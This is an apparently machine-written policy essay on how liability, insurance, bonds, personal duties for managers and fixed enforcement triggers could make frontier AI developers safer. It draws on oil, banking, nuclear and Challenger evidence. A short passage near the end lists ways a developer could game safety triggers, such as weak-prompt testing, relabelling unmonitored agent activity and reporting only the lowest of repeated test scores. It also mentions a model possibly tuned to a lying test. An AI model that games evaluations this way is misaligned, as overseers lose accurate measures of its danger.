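A small testing firm could never pay for a disaster its carelessness caused. Frontier developers are far richer, but some of the harms lawmakers fear would bankrupt them too. Who owns a company, how much the owners can lose and what its managers are paid for are separate issues, and blaming the danger on "profit-seeking owners" confuses them.

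An AI developer's owners may be founders, outside investors, a charity or a government. Most large companies have limited liability, so shareholders can lose what they invested but don't have to pay the company's remaining debts. The managers who decide when to release a model may hold many shares or none, and they may collect a bonus long before anyone discovers a fault. A law can change ownership, limited liability or managers' incentives without changing the other two.

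### Harm greater than a company's assets

A company is judgment-proof when it has too little money to pay for all the harm it may cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this weakens a company's reason to take care. A company with assets of $30,000 loses the same amount whether it causes $30,000 of damage or $100,000, so it ignores the difference.

Suppose that care costs x, that the chance of an accident given that care is p(x), and that an accident does harm H. Society does best when the company chooses the x that minimises:

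x + p(x) × H

If the company must pay for any accident but has assets A that are smaller than H, it instead minimises:

x + p(x) × A

Suppose $1 billion of safety work would cut the chance of a $500 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. On average the work saves society 0.5% of $500 billion, or $2.5 billion. A company with $50 billion in assets saves only 0.5% of $50 billion, or $0.25 billion, so it doesn't do the work. The work would pay for itself only if the company had at least $200 billion in assets.

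This calculation assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any accident it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care. The company in the example could then escape liability by doing the safety work, which would save it 1% of its assets instead of 0.5%, so the work would pay for itself once the company had $100 billion. Shavell proved more generally that a negligence rule can induce proper care in companies with too little money for strict liability to do so. But under negligence, a court has to know which precautions a careful company would have taken, and few people agree on that for frontier AI.

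The largest developers have more to lose than the cash they hold. In October 2025 a sale of employees' shares valued OpenAI at about $500 billion. If a disaster would wipe out that whole value, its owners would gain $2.5 billion from the precaution in the example even if nobody sued. Victims could collect much less than the valuation, because it mostly reflects expected future profits, which the disaster would have destroyed. Owners who expect to lose to a competitor anyway have less incentive to prevent a disaster, because they have less future profit to protect.

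The judgment-proof problem is worst for contractors and small developers, and for harms too large for any company to pay for. A company with $50 billion could pay many times over for $1 billion in damage, the threshold in the state AI laws.

### What bonds did in the Texas oil fields

Oil and gas producers have to plug wells they no longer use, but a small producer can go bankrupt first and leave the state to plug its wells. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every producer to hold a bond or similar cover. A bond is a guarantee, usually from an insurer, to pay if the company doesn't meet its obligations. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that insurers set the price based on a driller's finances and safety record.

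The bond requirement took effect for each company when its yearly licence came up for renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, so companies couldn't delay their renewal. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) uses this timing to compare the output of companies that already needed a bond with that of similar companies that didn't yet.

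Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* reports that 28% of the smallest fifth of companies left the industry in the year the rule took effect, up from 17% the year before, while the rate for the largest fifth stayed at 7%. It also reports that companies that left the industry abandoned 65% fewer wells per lease than before, and that violations of water-protection rules fell by 25%. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes from a well out of control, fell by about two thirds, or by 51% when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana to allow for wider trends.

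The effect on production was modest. Output fell by about 5% among the smallest four fifths of companies, and most of that production moved to larger companies with better records. The figure for blowouts is less certain than the others because Boomhower couldn't reliably match blowouts to individual companies.

Bonds had no visible effect on large drillers' violations. These companies could already pay for the damage they did, so they had little reason to change. The Texas result is a good argument for requiring cover from an AI contractor or a thinly funded developer, but it gives little reason to expect that a similar bond would change how OpenAI or Google behaves.

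A bond also has to be large enough. For wells on federal land, the minimum is $150,000 per lease, or $500,000 for all of a company's wells in one state, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026). A company with 300 wells in a state could meet the statewide minimum with less than $1,700 per well, far below the usual cost of plugging one. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* describes companies that see no point in plugging wells to recover such small bonds. One of them, Remnant, took over several hundred ageing wells in 2015 and filed for bankruptcy within four years.

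Raising bond amounts is politically difficult. In December 2025, Wyoming oil and gas producers welcomed a delay to a 1,400% increase (Cowboy State Daily, *Wyoming Oil And Gas Operators Cheer Delay Of Biden-Era 1,400% Bond Rate*, 2025). The state's industry association pointed out that small local companies produce a third of Wyoming's oil and gas.

### Parent companies and subsidiaries

A rich company can make part of itself judgment-proof by putting dangerous work in a subsidiary, a separate company that it owns. If the subsidiary goes bankrupt, the parent usually loses only the money it invested.

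The US Supreme Court strengthened this protection in 1998, in *United States v. Bestfoods*. Some federal appeals courts had made parent companies pay to clean up a bankrupt subsidiary's toxic site if the parent controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. The Supreme Court held that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting facility itself. Parents in regions where courts had already taken this narrow view gained no new protection, so their plants made a natural comparison group.

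In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) used this difference to study the plants of 6,953 parent companies. Plants whose parents had gained protection released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground over the next five years than the comparison plants. They also made 15% to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to prevent pollution. Output and employment barely changed, so the extra pollution seems to have come from weaker prevention rather than more production.

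The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries with weaker finances, as Shavell's theory predicts, and also in companies whose executives' pay rose most with swings in the share price.

Paying managers in share options can reward them for taking risks that are bad for shareholders. Suppose a manager has an option to buy shares at $100 each. A cautious plan would raise the share price to $105 for certain, while a risky plan has an equal chance of raising it to $140 or cutting it to $50. The risky plan is worse for shareholders because the average price would be $95. But the manager's option pays $5 per share under the cautious plan and an average of $20 under the risky one, since the manager doesn't use it if the price falls.

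Companies can sell a liability instead of placing it in a subsidiary. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found that low-revenue American wells were especially likely to pass to low-revenue companies. The new owners produced about as much from the wells but were less likely to plug them.

California counts affiliates' revenue when it decides which developers are large, so a developer can't escape the stricter duties by splitting itself up. But this rule doesn't determine who pays victims. A developer could still put its riskiest testing in a subsidiary with few assets, and a court might not make the parent pay for harm the subsidiary causes.

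Making lenders liable can have the opposite effect. A 2008 court decision against Apex Oil stopped bankruptcy from wiping out certain pollution liabilities, so the company's lenders stood to lose more. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) found that firms near bankruptcy then cut their emissions of the chemicals concerned and paid more to borrow. AI developers rely on outside finance for data centres, so lenders could put similar pressure on them, but only if the lenders could tell safe developers from dangerous ones.

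### Do profit-seeking owners make a firm less safe?

The most worrying evidence comes from nursing homes. Private equity funds buy companies, often with mostly borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within several years. Atul Gupta, Sabrina Howell and two co-authors studied what happened to older patients on short stays after such funds bought American nursing homes. The homes tended to admit healthier patients after the purchase, so a simple comparison of death rates would be misleading. The researchers corrected for this by using each patient's distance from different homes, which affects which one the patient enters. In the version they published in 2024, private equity ownership raised deaths among these patients by 11%. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also fell.

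Most American nursing homes are run for profit. The study is therefore better evidence about one kind of for-profit owner, with heavy debts and a plan to sell, than about the profit motive in general.

Nuclear power produced a different result. From the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of America's reactors to companies that sold electricity in a competitive market. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors before and after the sales with those that the utilities kept. It found that safety had improved at the sold reactors, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect it. Those reactors had fewer fires and unplanned shutdowns, even though they generated much more power.

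Hausman (2014), in a summary for the London School of Economics, suggests that the new owners took more care because each day of shutdown cost them large profits. A utility that could pass its costs on to customers had less to lose. This explanation depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Hausman warns that the result might not hold under weaker rules, or for a plant that is about to close for good. She also notes that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe, which is the risk that matters most.

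Researchers dispute whether the sales made reactors safer. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods, and found a much smaller effect on unplanned shutdowns. The effect became statistically insignificant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*. Neither side found that the sales made reactors more dangerous.

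The two industries may differ because an accident costs a reactor's owner more than it costs a nursing home's. A reactor earns nothing while the regulator keeps it closed, but a nursing home that loses a patient can usually fill the bed. The European Commission can order a model off the market, so AI developers would be closer to the reactor owners' position under European rules than under the American state laws.

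Public ownership doesn't solve the problem either. David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared publicly and privately owned American power plants, hospitals and water utilities in a 2016 article. The public ones broke clean-air and drinking-water laws more often, and regulators were less likely to penalise them. When a regulator fines a city's water company, the residents whom the law protects pay the fine, and public managers can ask politicians to intervene. The managers of a state-owned AI laboratory might care less about sales, but another part of the same government would have to punish the laboratory for breaking the rules.

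### Who can enforce OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later ran its business through a company that the nonprofit controlled. In October 2025 it turned that company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares. Microsoft had about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

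OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee the use of charitable assets, not to oppose the change, and it agreed to several conditions. The Foundation keeps the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair can't be one of the company's directors but can observe their meetings.

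Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

| Arrangement | What it requires or allows | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
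| OpenAI Foundation's control | The Foundation appoints and removes the company's directors | The Foundation's board |
| Conditions of OpenAI's restructuring | Directors put the mission first on safety; a committee can stop a release | Attorneys general of Delaware and California |
| Anthropic's trust | Trustees elect directors and must serve the company's public purpose | Anthropic, and groups of large, long-standing shareholders |
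| Public benefit duty at both companies | Directors balance profit, the public purpose and the people affected | Shareholders with 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if the company is listed and that is less |

The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring are the strongest of the four because only they give a public official a direct role. The attorneys general can act against OpenAI without holding shares or waiting for an accident. However, they still need to learn that the directors put profit ahead of safety, and directors rarely record such a decision explicitly.

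The Foundation's control is weaker than it looks, because nearly all its directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect. The attorneys general gave it a year to have at least two directors who did not. The nonprofit's formal control had also proved weak in November 2023, when its board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Almost all the employees, many with valuable shares at stake, threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board.

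Anthropic's trust hasn't faced a public test of that kind. Trustees who hold no shares have less reason than investors to favour an early release, but they elect directors and do not run the company. The trust was already in place when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development, so an unusual ownership structure doesn't necessarily make a company keep a particular safety rule.

By the end of 2025, both companies had begun preparing to list their shares on a stock market, according to Reuters and the Financial Times. Listing makes it much easier for shareholders to sue over the public benefit duty. Shareholders in a private company worth $500 billion need a combined stake of $10 billion to sue, but in a listed company they need only $2 million of shares, which a campaign group or a few employees could own. Winning would still be hard, because Delaware law protects directors who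 make an informed decision without a personal conflict of interest.

A listed company must also tell investors about serious risks, and its shareholders and the Securities and Exchange Commission can sue if it misleads investors. These lawsuits protect people who lose money on the shares, so investors have little to sue over when an accident hurts only outsiders and leaves the share price unchanged.

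### Compulsory insurance

A company whose assets are small relative to the harm it could cause has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. In the example, the company has $50 billion and might cause $500 billion of harm. If it bought full cover, nine tenths of the premium would pay for losses that the company would not otherwise bear.

A law could require the company to buy this insurance. A premium that covered only expected losses would be $5 billion (1% of $500 billion) before the safety work and $2.5 billion after it. The company would therefore save $2.5 billion in premiums by spending $1 billion on safety, and its interest would match society's.

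This works only if the insurer can tell whether the company took the precaution. Otherwise the premium stays the same, and the fully insured company saves nothing by taking care. Shavell showed that compulsory insurance can then lead a company to take less care than it would without insurance. Suppose a different precaution had the same effect but cost only $200 million. The company would take it if uninsured, because it would cut its own expected losses by $250 million, but not if it had full cover from an insurer that couldn't check.

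*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) examines whether insurers would check frontier developers well enough. Insurers can inspect a company, charge it more for bad practices, refuse to cover it or leave it to pay the first part of any loss. Some have paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter rules. But others have underpriced their coverage to win customers, or helped clients hide information and comply only superficially.

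Trout thinks insurance has the most to add for catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers, because bystanders can't punish the company by taking their business elsewhere. For frontier AI, he proposes requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks, which he considers better than a broad requirement to buy ordinary insurance. The requirement would be designed to bring about a single specialised insurer for the few large developers, ideally a mutual that they own jointly. The law would bar a developer from using an insurer that it alone owned, since that would leave the whole risk inside the same company.

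Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, although he says it didn't fund the research. His proposal addresses the weakness Shavell identified. An insurer with a handful of clients could study each one closely, and without competitors it would have no need to cut premiums to win business. But if the developers owned the insurer, they might agree to require little of themselves. A public authority would need to supervise the insurer's standards, and that authority would face the same risk of capture as any regulator of this industry.

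American nuclear plants already share their risk under the Price-Anderson Act. Each plant carries its own insurance, and after a serious accident every reactor operator in the country has to contribute to the cost, which gives each operator a reason to care how safely the others run their plants. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) reports that the act required about $660 million of financial protection at the time, and the total has since grown to roughly $16 billion. Congress also capped the industry's liability, so the judgment-proof problem returns for any harm above the cap.

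AI developers have far less cover. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks, though one of its sources put the amount much lower. Even $300 million would pay for less than a thousandth of the disaster in the example. Requiring developers to insure the whole $500 billion would amount to a ban, because no insurer could provide it. A smaller requirement could still be worthwhile if it paid for inspections that nobody else carried out.

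### Bonds and minimum assets

A legislature could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of money. This keeps out companies that couldn't pay for the harm they cause, but it also keeps out some that ought to operate. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but is so unlikely to have an accident that its expected losses are only $100,000. A careful owner willing to pay $100,000 might not have $2 million. Shavell repeats the warning in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem* (2005), that such requirements can exclude companies that have few assets but should be allowed in.

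For frontier AI, a high minimum would protect the richest developers from new competitors without making those developers any safer. Bonds are better suited to limited obligations. For example, a testing contractor could post a bond large enough to pay for investigating an accident in its test network and notifying everyone affected. Before setting the price, the insurer selling the bond would want to know whether the contractor had checked its network, as in Texas.

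### Personal duties for senior managers

Shavell also considered criminal penalties, which can deter people who have too little money for a fine to matter. They are expensive to impose because the state has to prove individual guilt and pay for prisons. Britain has tried an intermediate approach for its banks.

After the financial crisis of 2008, British regulators found it hard to hold senior bankers responsible, partly because committees had made many of the decisions. Since March 2016 each bank has had to give named senior managers written responsibility for particular parts of its business. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those parts, the regulator can penalise the manager responsible, but it must show that the manager didn't take the steps a reasonable person in the same job would have taken. The bank is not allowed to pay the manager's fine.

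A 2018 failure at the bank TSB closely resembles the contractor problem in AI testing. TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system run by a supplier, and many customers couldn't use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023 the regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 because he had not done enough to make sure the bank supervised that supplier. Regulators had already fined the bank almost £49 million.

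A similar AI law could require each developer to name the person responsible for release decisions, for the security of its models' weights and for outside testing. When contractors' test networks were found to be open to the internet in 2026, several people at each developer could reasonably have thought that someone else was checking them. A manager assigned that duty in writing would have had a personal reason to ask for the result of a connection test. The EU's Code of Practice already asks signatories to allocate responsibility for systemic risks, but the Commission fines the company rather than the people responsible.

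There is little evidence that the British system prevents harm. In a 2020 review, about 95% of the firms that the banking regulator surveyed said the system had improved individuals' behaviour, but firms have little reason to tell their regulator otherwise. Regulators have punished few senior managers under it. Some managers may respond to the system by collecting paperwork to defend themselves, and good candidates may turn down the riskiest jobs.

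A fine of £81,620 would mean little to an AI executive with shares worth tens of millions of dollars. Executives would lose more from a ban on holding senior jobs, or from a rule that deferred part of their pay for several years and cancelled it if a serious concealed fault came to light. British banks already have to defer part of senior managers' bonuses in this way. For AI executives, the deferred pay would have to include shares as well as cash bonuses, because most of the gain from an early release would come through shares.

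## What emergencies and deadlines do to enforcement

A manager who is personally accountable for safety may still skip a check in the week before a launch, and a regulator may overlook the omission during a national emergency. Pressure here means any circumstance that changes what a company or regulator would lose by applying a safety rule on time. The deterrence condition is q × F > G, where q is the chance of a sanction, F is its size, and G is the company's gain from a breach. Pressure usually weakens deterrence by raising G or lowering q.

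A deadline raises G briefly, because a check that takes three days may delay the launch by three days. Irregular's chief executive cited time pressures when he explained why the company's test network was open to the internet. The pressure from a competitor's lead lasts longer. A developer that is behind expects to lose customers every week it waits, and its government may worry that the delay helps a rival country.

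Economic dependence on a company lowers q, since a regulator will hesitate to withdraw a model that hospitals and banks rely on. Large banks already seem to benefit from such dependence. In *Bank Regulation* (2011), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports that some officials and an industry group told it that large banks short of capital were more likely than small ones to get financial help or extra time. A national emergency can also lower q, by keeping inspectors at home or making the government need the company's help.

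Public anger after an accident usually tightens enforcement. Congress ordered bank regulators to act sooner after the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, and it tightened aircraft certification after the 737 MAX crashes. An emergency has the same effect if people blame the regulated product for it. But anger comes after the harm and may fade before officials finish writing the new rules. It can also push a regulator to punish bad luck, or to focus on preventing a repeat of the last accident and neglect other risks.

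### When leniency makes sense

Forbearance is a regulator's choice not to apply a rule it could apply. The regulator may waive a fine, extend a deadline or let a failing company stay open.

The best argument for forbearance is that a strict rule can make an emergency worse. Banks hold capital to absorb losses, but a bank that must keep its capital above a fixed level can't use it in a recession and may stop lending instead. An industry group raised a similar objection with GAO. An emergency may also make compliance impossible. If the laboratory that tests a factory's waste water has closed, fining the factory won't get the water tested.

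An AI regulator could face the same choice. Suppose attackers are exploiting an unknown flaw in hospital software. A developer has a model that could find and repair the flaw, but has completed only half of the tests its safety framework requires. Letting a few hospitals use the model under supervision might prevent more harm than finishing the tests first.

The argument against forbearance is that companies prepare less for emergencies if they expect it. Suppose a company can keep trained reserve staff for $2 million a year. Each year there is a 10% chance of an emergency in which a company without reserves would miss its safety checks and face a $30 million sanction. The expected sanction is $3 million a year, so the company pays for the reserves. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the regulator will waive the sanction, the expected sanction falls to $1.5 million, and the company saves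 money by having no reserves. It would then be short of staff in the next emergency, and the shortage would look like a good reason for leniency.

### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. Cold stiffens the rubber, so it seals more slowly. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* gives the temperature at liftoff as 36°F (2°C).

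NASA managers objected that the data didn't prove a link between cold and damage, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then talked privately and came back in favour of launching, although they had no new data and their engineers still disagreed. Bob Lund, the company's vice-president of engineering, had first sided with the engineers, but according to the Online Ethics Center he reversed himself under pressure from NASA and his own management. Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night it was trying to prove that the launch was unsafe.

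The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident called the decision to launch "flawed". The officials who made it didn't know that Thiokol had originally advised against launching in writing, or that its engineers were still opposed. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. It also found that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer.

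The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first read the Challenger commission's report as a story of "amoral, calculating managers" who broke rules to keep to a schedule. She changed her mind after months of reading about 5,000 pages of testimony. She told Times Higher Education that the apparent violations were consistent with NASA's own rules and that the commission had made a mistake. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* describes the launch as a disastrous mistake rather than misconduct.

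Vaughan's explanation is that small deviations gradually became accepted, a process she called the normalization of deviance. From 1981, some O-rings came back from flights scorched, which the design did not allow for. Engineers studied the damage, concluded that the joint still had a safety margin, and accepted that amount of scorching. When a later flight had slightly worse damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted rather than with the original design. Each step followed procedure, and by 1986 NASA was routinely flying with damage that nobody had expected to see.

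The two accounts overlap, because the commission also described how NASA and Thiokol failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. But the accounts differ over what the managers believed. *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre that managed the boosters, says the commission's view was that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. It adds that this interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident.

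Penalties for concealment might have stopped the managers if they were hiding a danger they recognised, but larger penalties would have done little if they thought the risk was acceptable, because they wouldn't have believed they were breaking a rule. Vaughan's account better explains why NASA kept flying for years with damaged seals, while the commission's better explains the night before the launch, when a contractor withdrew its warning after NASA objected.

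AI testing could weaken in the same way. SecureBio had four days to test OpenAI's Astra model instead of the agreed five. If nothing goes wrong, four days may start to seem normal, and the next cut will start from there. A written minimum that only someone outside the launch team could waive would make such cuts easier to notice. A contractor's original advice should also go directly to the person who decides on the release, so that the contractor's managers can't soften it.

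### The leniency policy of March 2020

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relaxed its enforcement on 26 March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. *COVID-19 Implications for EPA’s Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Program* (Bodine, 2020), the memorandum that set out the policy, cited shortages of staff and laboratory capacity as the reason. The EPA did not expect to penalise companies for missing routine monitoring, sampling, training or reports if they could document that the pandemic was the cause and the EPA agreed.

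Under the policy, companies still had to operate safely, report accidental releases and make every effort to comply. The EPA expected drinking-water systems to keep sampling as usual, and it did not excuse crimes. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19* compares the policy in principle with the discretion federal agencies have used in other unusual situations. The oil industry's main lobby had asked for relief six days before the EPA issued the policy, according to Grist's *The EPA cut back enforcement during COVID*, but the request alone doesn't establish regulatory capture.

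The memorandum gave no end date. Wilner (2020) reported that Democratic lawmakers, several states and the EPA's inspector general criticised the policy, and that the agency ended it on 31 August. Companies didn't have to make up missed monitoring that was due more often than every three months, so some gaps in the record were permanent.

Waiving reporting requirements can weaken a pollution limit even if the limit stays in force, because the EPA learns about many breaches from companies' own reports. If those reports normally reveal half of all excess emissions and a waiver cuts that share to a quarter, the chance of detecting a breach through them falls by half.

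*The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Persico and Johnson, 2021) tested whether pollution rose by comparing counties that had many industrial sites releasing toxic chemicals with counties that had fewer, before and after the announcement. The published article reports that pollution in the first group rose by 11.8% relative to the second. The estimates control for stay-at-home orders and how far people travelled, because lockdowns also changed traffic.

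This evidence is suggestive, but the air sensors can't show which plant caused the increase or whether it broke a rule. The effects on health are less certain. The published article links the policy to 53% more COVID-19 cases and 10.6% more deaths, while an earlier version put the increases at about 39% and 19%, according to E&E News' *Study of emissions and virus deaths implicates EPA policy*. *Association of temporary Environmental Protection Agency regulation suspension with industrial economic viability*, a smaller study of California counties, found signs that oil companies kept polluting at their usual level during the lockdown but too little evidence to say the same of manufacturers.

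Only about 300 of more than 49,600 facilities with water permits (0.6%) had formally used the exemption, Bodine told lawmakers, according to The Hill's *Dozens of facilities skipping out on EPA pollution monitoring have prior offenses*. But *More Permission to Pollute*, by EDGI, a group that tracks federal environmental data, counted 16,550 facilities that filed their water reports late or not at all. Some would have been late in any year, but the count still shows that the number of formal claims is a poor measure of how much information the EPA lost.

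The 35-day federal government shutdown of 2018 and 2019 provides a cleaner test, because no pandemic was closing workplaces at the time. The EPA sent many of its inspectors home for about four weeks of the shutdown. Penn State's *Power plants may emit more pollution during government shutdowns* reports that particle pollution within three kilometres of coal-fired power plants rose by an amount equal to 12% to 22% of the usual national level. Emissions of sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides did not detectably change. The EPA has monitored those gases continuously since 1995, and that monitoring didn't depend on the inspectors.

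*Firm Behavior under Unanticipated Change in Regulation* (Zhang, Li and Khanna, 2020), an earlier draft, explains the rise with a model in which companies cut their compliance effort when enforcement weakens temporarily. Automatic monitoring removes much of the opportunity to do this. An AI regulator could require developers to send it automatic records of which internal agents their monitoring covers, so that oversight would continue when inspectors were absent. The regulator would still need people to check that the records were accurate.

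### Bank closures and elections

Political pressure can delay enforcement even when the regulator is able to act. For example, a politician facing an election has a reason to put off closing a failing bank, because closing it hurts employees and borrowers immediately, while the losses from leaving it open build up later.

*The Politics of Bank Failures* (Brown and Dinç, 2005) examines large private banks in 21 emerging markets in the 1990s. About a quarter of the banks failed within seven years. Governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or withdraw its licence before an election than after it. This pattern remained after the study controlled for differences between the banks and for economic conditions, which matter because a government might also keep weak banks alive by stimulating the economy before an election.

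The same thing happens in the United States. Liu and Ngo (2013), in *Elections, Political Competition and Bank Failure*, found that banks were about 45% less likely to fail in the year before an election for state governor. A bank's health doesn't determine when a state votes, so the timing is hard to explain without politics. They attribute the whole effect to a lack of political competition.

Voters also elect the attorneys general who enforce the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. An attorney general might delay a case that threatened a large local employer, or hurry one that would please voters angry about an accident. Neither study measures the second possibility.

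### The case for fixed rules

A regulator may promise to be strict and then find that leniency is the better choice once an emergency begins. Economists call this time inconsistency. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the argument its standard form in a 1977 article. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want anyone to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences. But once people have built houses there, protecting them is better than letting them flood. People build despite the announcement because they foresee this.

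The company that saved money on reserve staff reasoned the same way. Before the emergency, the regulator wants companies to believe that it will impose the $30 million sanction. During the emergency, the sanction can't produce trained staff, so even honest and well-informed officials will waive it.

A legislature can avoid the problem by deciding in advance what the regulator must do. But the rule will sometimes require the wrong action, because nobody can foresee every emergency.

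American bank regulation moved in this direction in 1991. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) had examined 72 cases of banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half, supervision neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the underlying problem. Regulators preferred to work with banks informally, although GAO found that banks were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest measures. GAO concluded that regulators should have acted more forcefully in 37 of the cases, and it proposed a "tripwire" system.

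Congress adopted such a system later that year under the name "prompt corrective action". The law sorts banks into five categories by their capital, roughly what would be left for the owners if a bank paid all its debts. A bank that falls below the adequate level must submit a plan to restore its capital. If its tangible equity, a strict measure of capital, falls to 2% of its assets, regulators must generally close it within 90 days. Another course is allowed only if the bank's main regulator and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which protects depositors, both agree to it and record their reasons.

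### How the bank triggers performed

The law had its first severe test in the financial crisis that began in 2007. GAO counted 569 banks that fell below the adequate level between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed and 223 were still in trouble at the end of the period. Another 46 had closed or merged at little or no cost to the deposit insurance fund, and only 30 had recovered.

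All 270 failures cost the fund money, although the law's main purpose was to prevent such losses. The median loss was 27.7% of a bank's assets, and 29.1% among the 25 banks that failed without setting off a trigger. After adjusting for the banks' finances, GAO found that the triggers were associated with losses one to three percentage points lower, but this difference could be due to chance.

The triggers came too late because a bank's capital falls only after it records its losses. Borrowers stop paying before the bank records the full loss, so trouble shows up first in bad loans, low earnings or a shortage of assets the bank can sell quickly. Using a model built from such measures, GAO estimated that the 25 banks that had escaped the triggers had about a 20% chance of failing within a year, compared with 3% for healthy banks.

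More than 80% of the banks that failed had been on regulators' watch lists, for over a year on average. Regulators could have acted during that time, but in many cases they did nothing or waited until the last days before the trigger.

People disagreed about who or what was to blame. The regulators' own inspectors general found that regulators had applied the triggers appropriately, but that the sudden downturn and the reliance on capital had limited the results (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011). A critic quoted in American Banker's *GAO Becomes Bank Ally in Claiming Regulators Too Focused on Capital Levels* complained that regulators had failed to act even where capital was "blinking red". The watch-list evidence suggests that the law forced officials to act at the end of a bank's decline but left them free to hesitate earlier, when action would have been more useful.

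These figures can't show how many banks would have failed without the law. According to officials, many banks held extra capital to stay clear of the triggers, which probably prevented some failures. The 90-day rule also helped state regulators close banks despite heavy pressure to leave them open.

### What could set off an AI trigger

The four AI laws use computing thresholds to decide who has to comply, but none obliges a regulator to restrict a model when a measurement reaches a set level. A legislature that wanted such a rule would need something to measure. Each of these candidates has a weakness:

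| Measure | Possible trigger | How a developer could stay under it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous ability | A test score above a set level | Test the model with weak prompts or too little time |
| Monitoring of internal agents | Too much activity that no monitor covers | Label some of the activity as outside the count |
| Serious incidents | More than a set number in a year | Look less carefully, or classify incidents as minor |
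| Overdue repairs | A serious fault still open after 30 days | Declare the fault fixed, or less serious |
| Computing power | A training run above a set size | Get more ability from the same computing |

Incidents, like a fall in a bank's capital, may appear only after the damage is done. Test scores and gaps in monitoring give earlier warning but are easier to dispute. A law could require a modest step in response to early signs, such as a review by outside evaluators within two weeks, and block release only on stronger evidence.

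Staying under a trigger can be legitimate. Banks that held more capital became safer, and a developer that lowered its model's score by removing a dangerous ability would also be doing what the law intended. The problem is a developer that lowers the score without reducing the danger. When an xAI model scored just under the company's own limit for lying, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had become more honest or xAI had tuned it to the test.

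Random variation in scores makes it easier for a developer to pass a safety test by repeating it. Suppose a model scores 52% on average, which is over the 50% limit, but has a 25% chance of scoring below the limit on any single test. A developer that runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score has a 76% chance of passing (1 − 0.75⁵). A regulator could require developers to report every result, or could run the test itself without announcing the date.

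A trigger will also stop some safe models. In the running example, a month's delay costs the developer $20 million and an accident does $5 billion of harm. If only one alarm in ten is real, and a month of repairs after a real alarm removes a 10% risk of the accident, each delay prevents $50 million of harm on average. The delay is then worthwhile unless customers lose more than $30 million by waiting. Frequent false alarms would still reduce political support for the rule, and a legislature under pressure can repeal it.

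An exception modelled on the 90-day rule would leave some room for emergencies. A model could stay on the market only if two authorities agreed in writing, published their reasons and set an end date. The developer whose model could repair hospital software might get such an exception for supervised use.

Even this might not work against a company that the economy depends on. During the financial crisis, American regulators used emergency powers to rescue some large banks because they feared that the banks' failure would undermine confidence in the whole banking system. Smaller banks mostly remained subject to the triggers. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, each could plausibly claim to be too important to stop. A regulator could weaken that claim in advance by requiring hospitals, banks and public agencies to keep a second supplier ready.

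## The AI incidents of 2026 and the regulators' response

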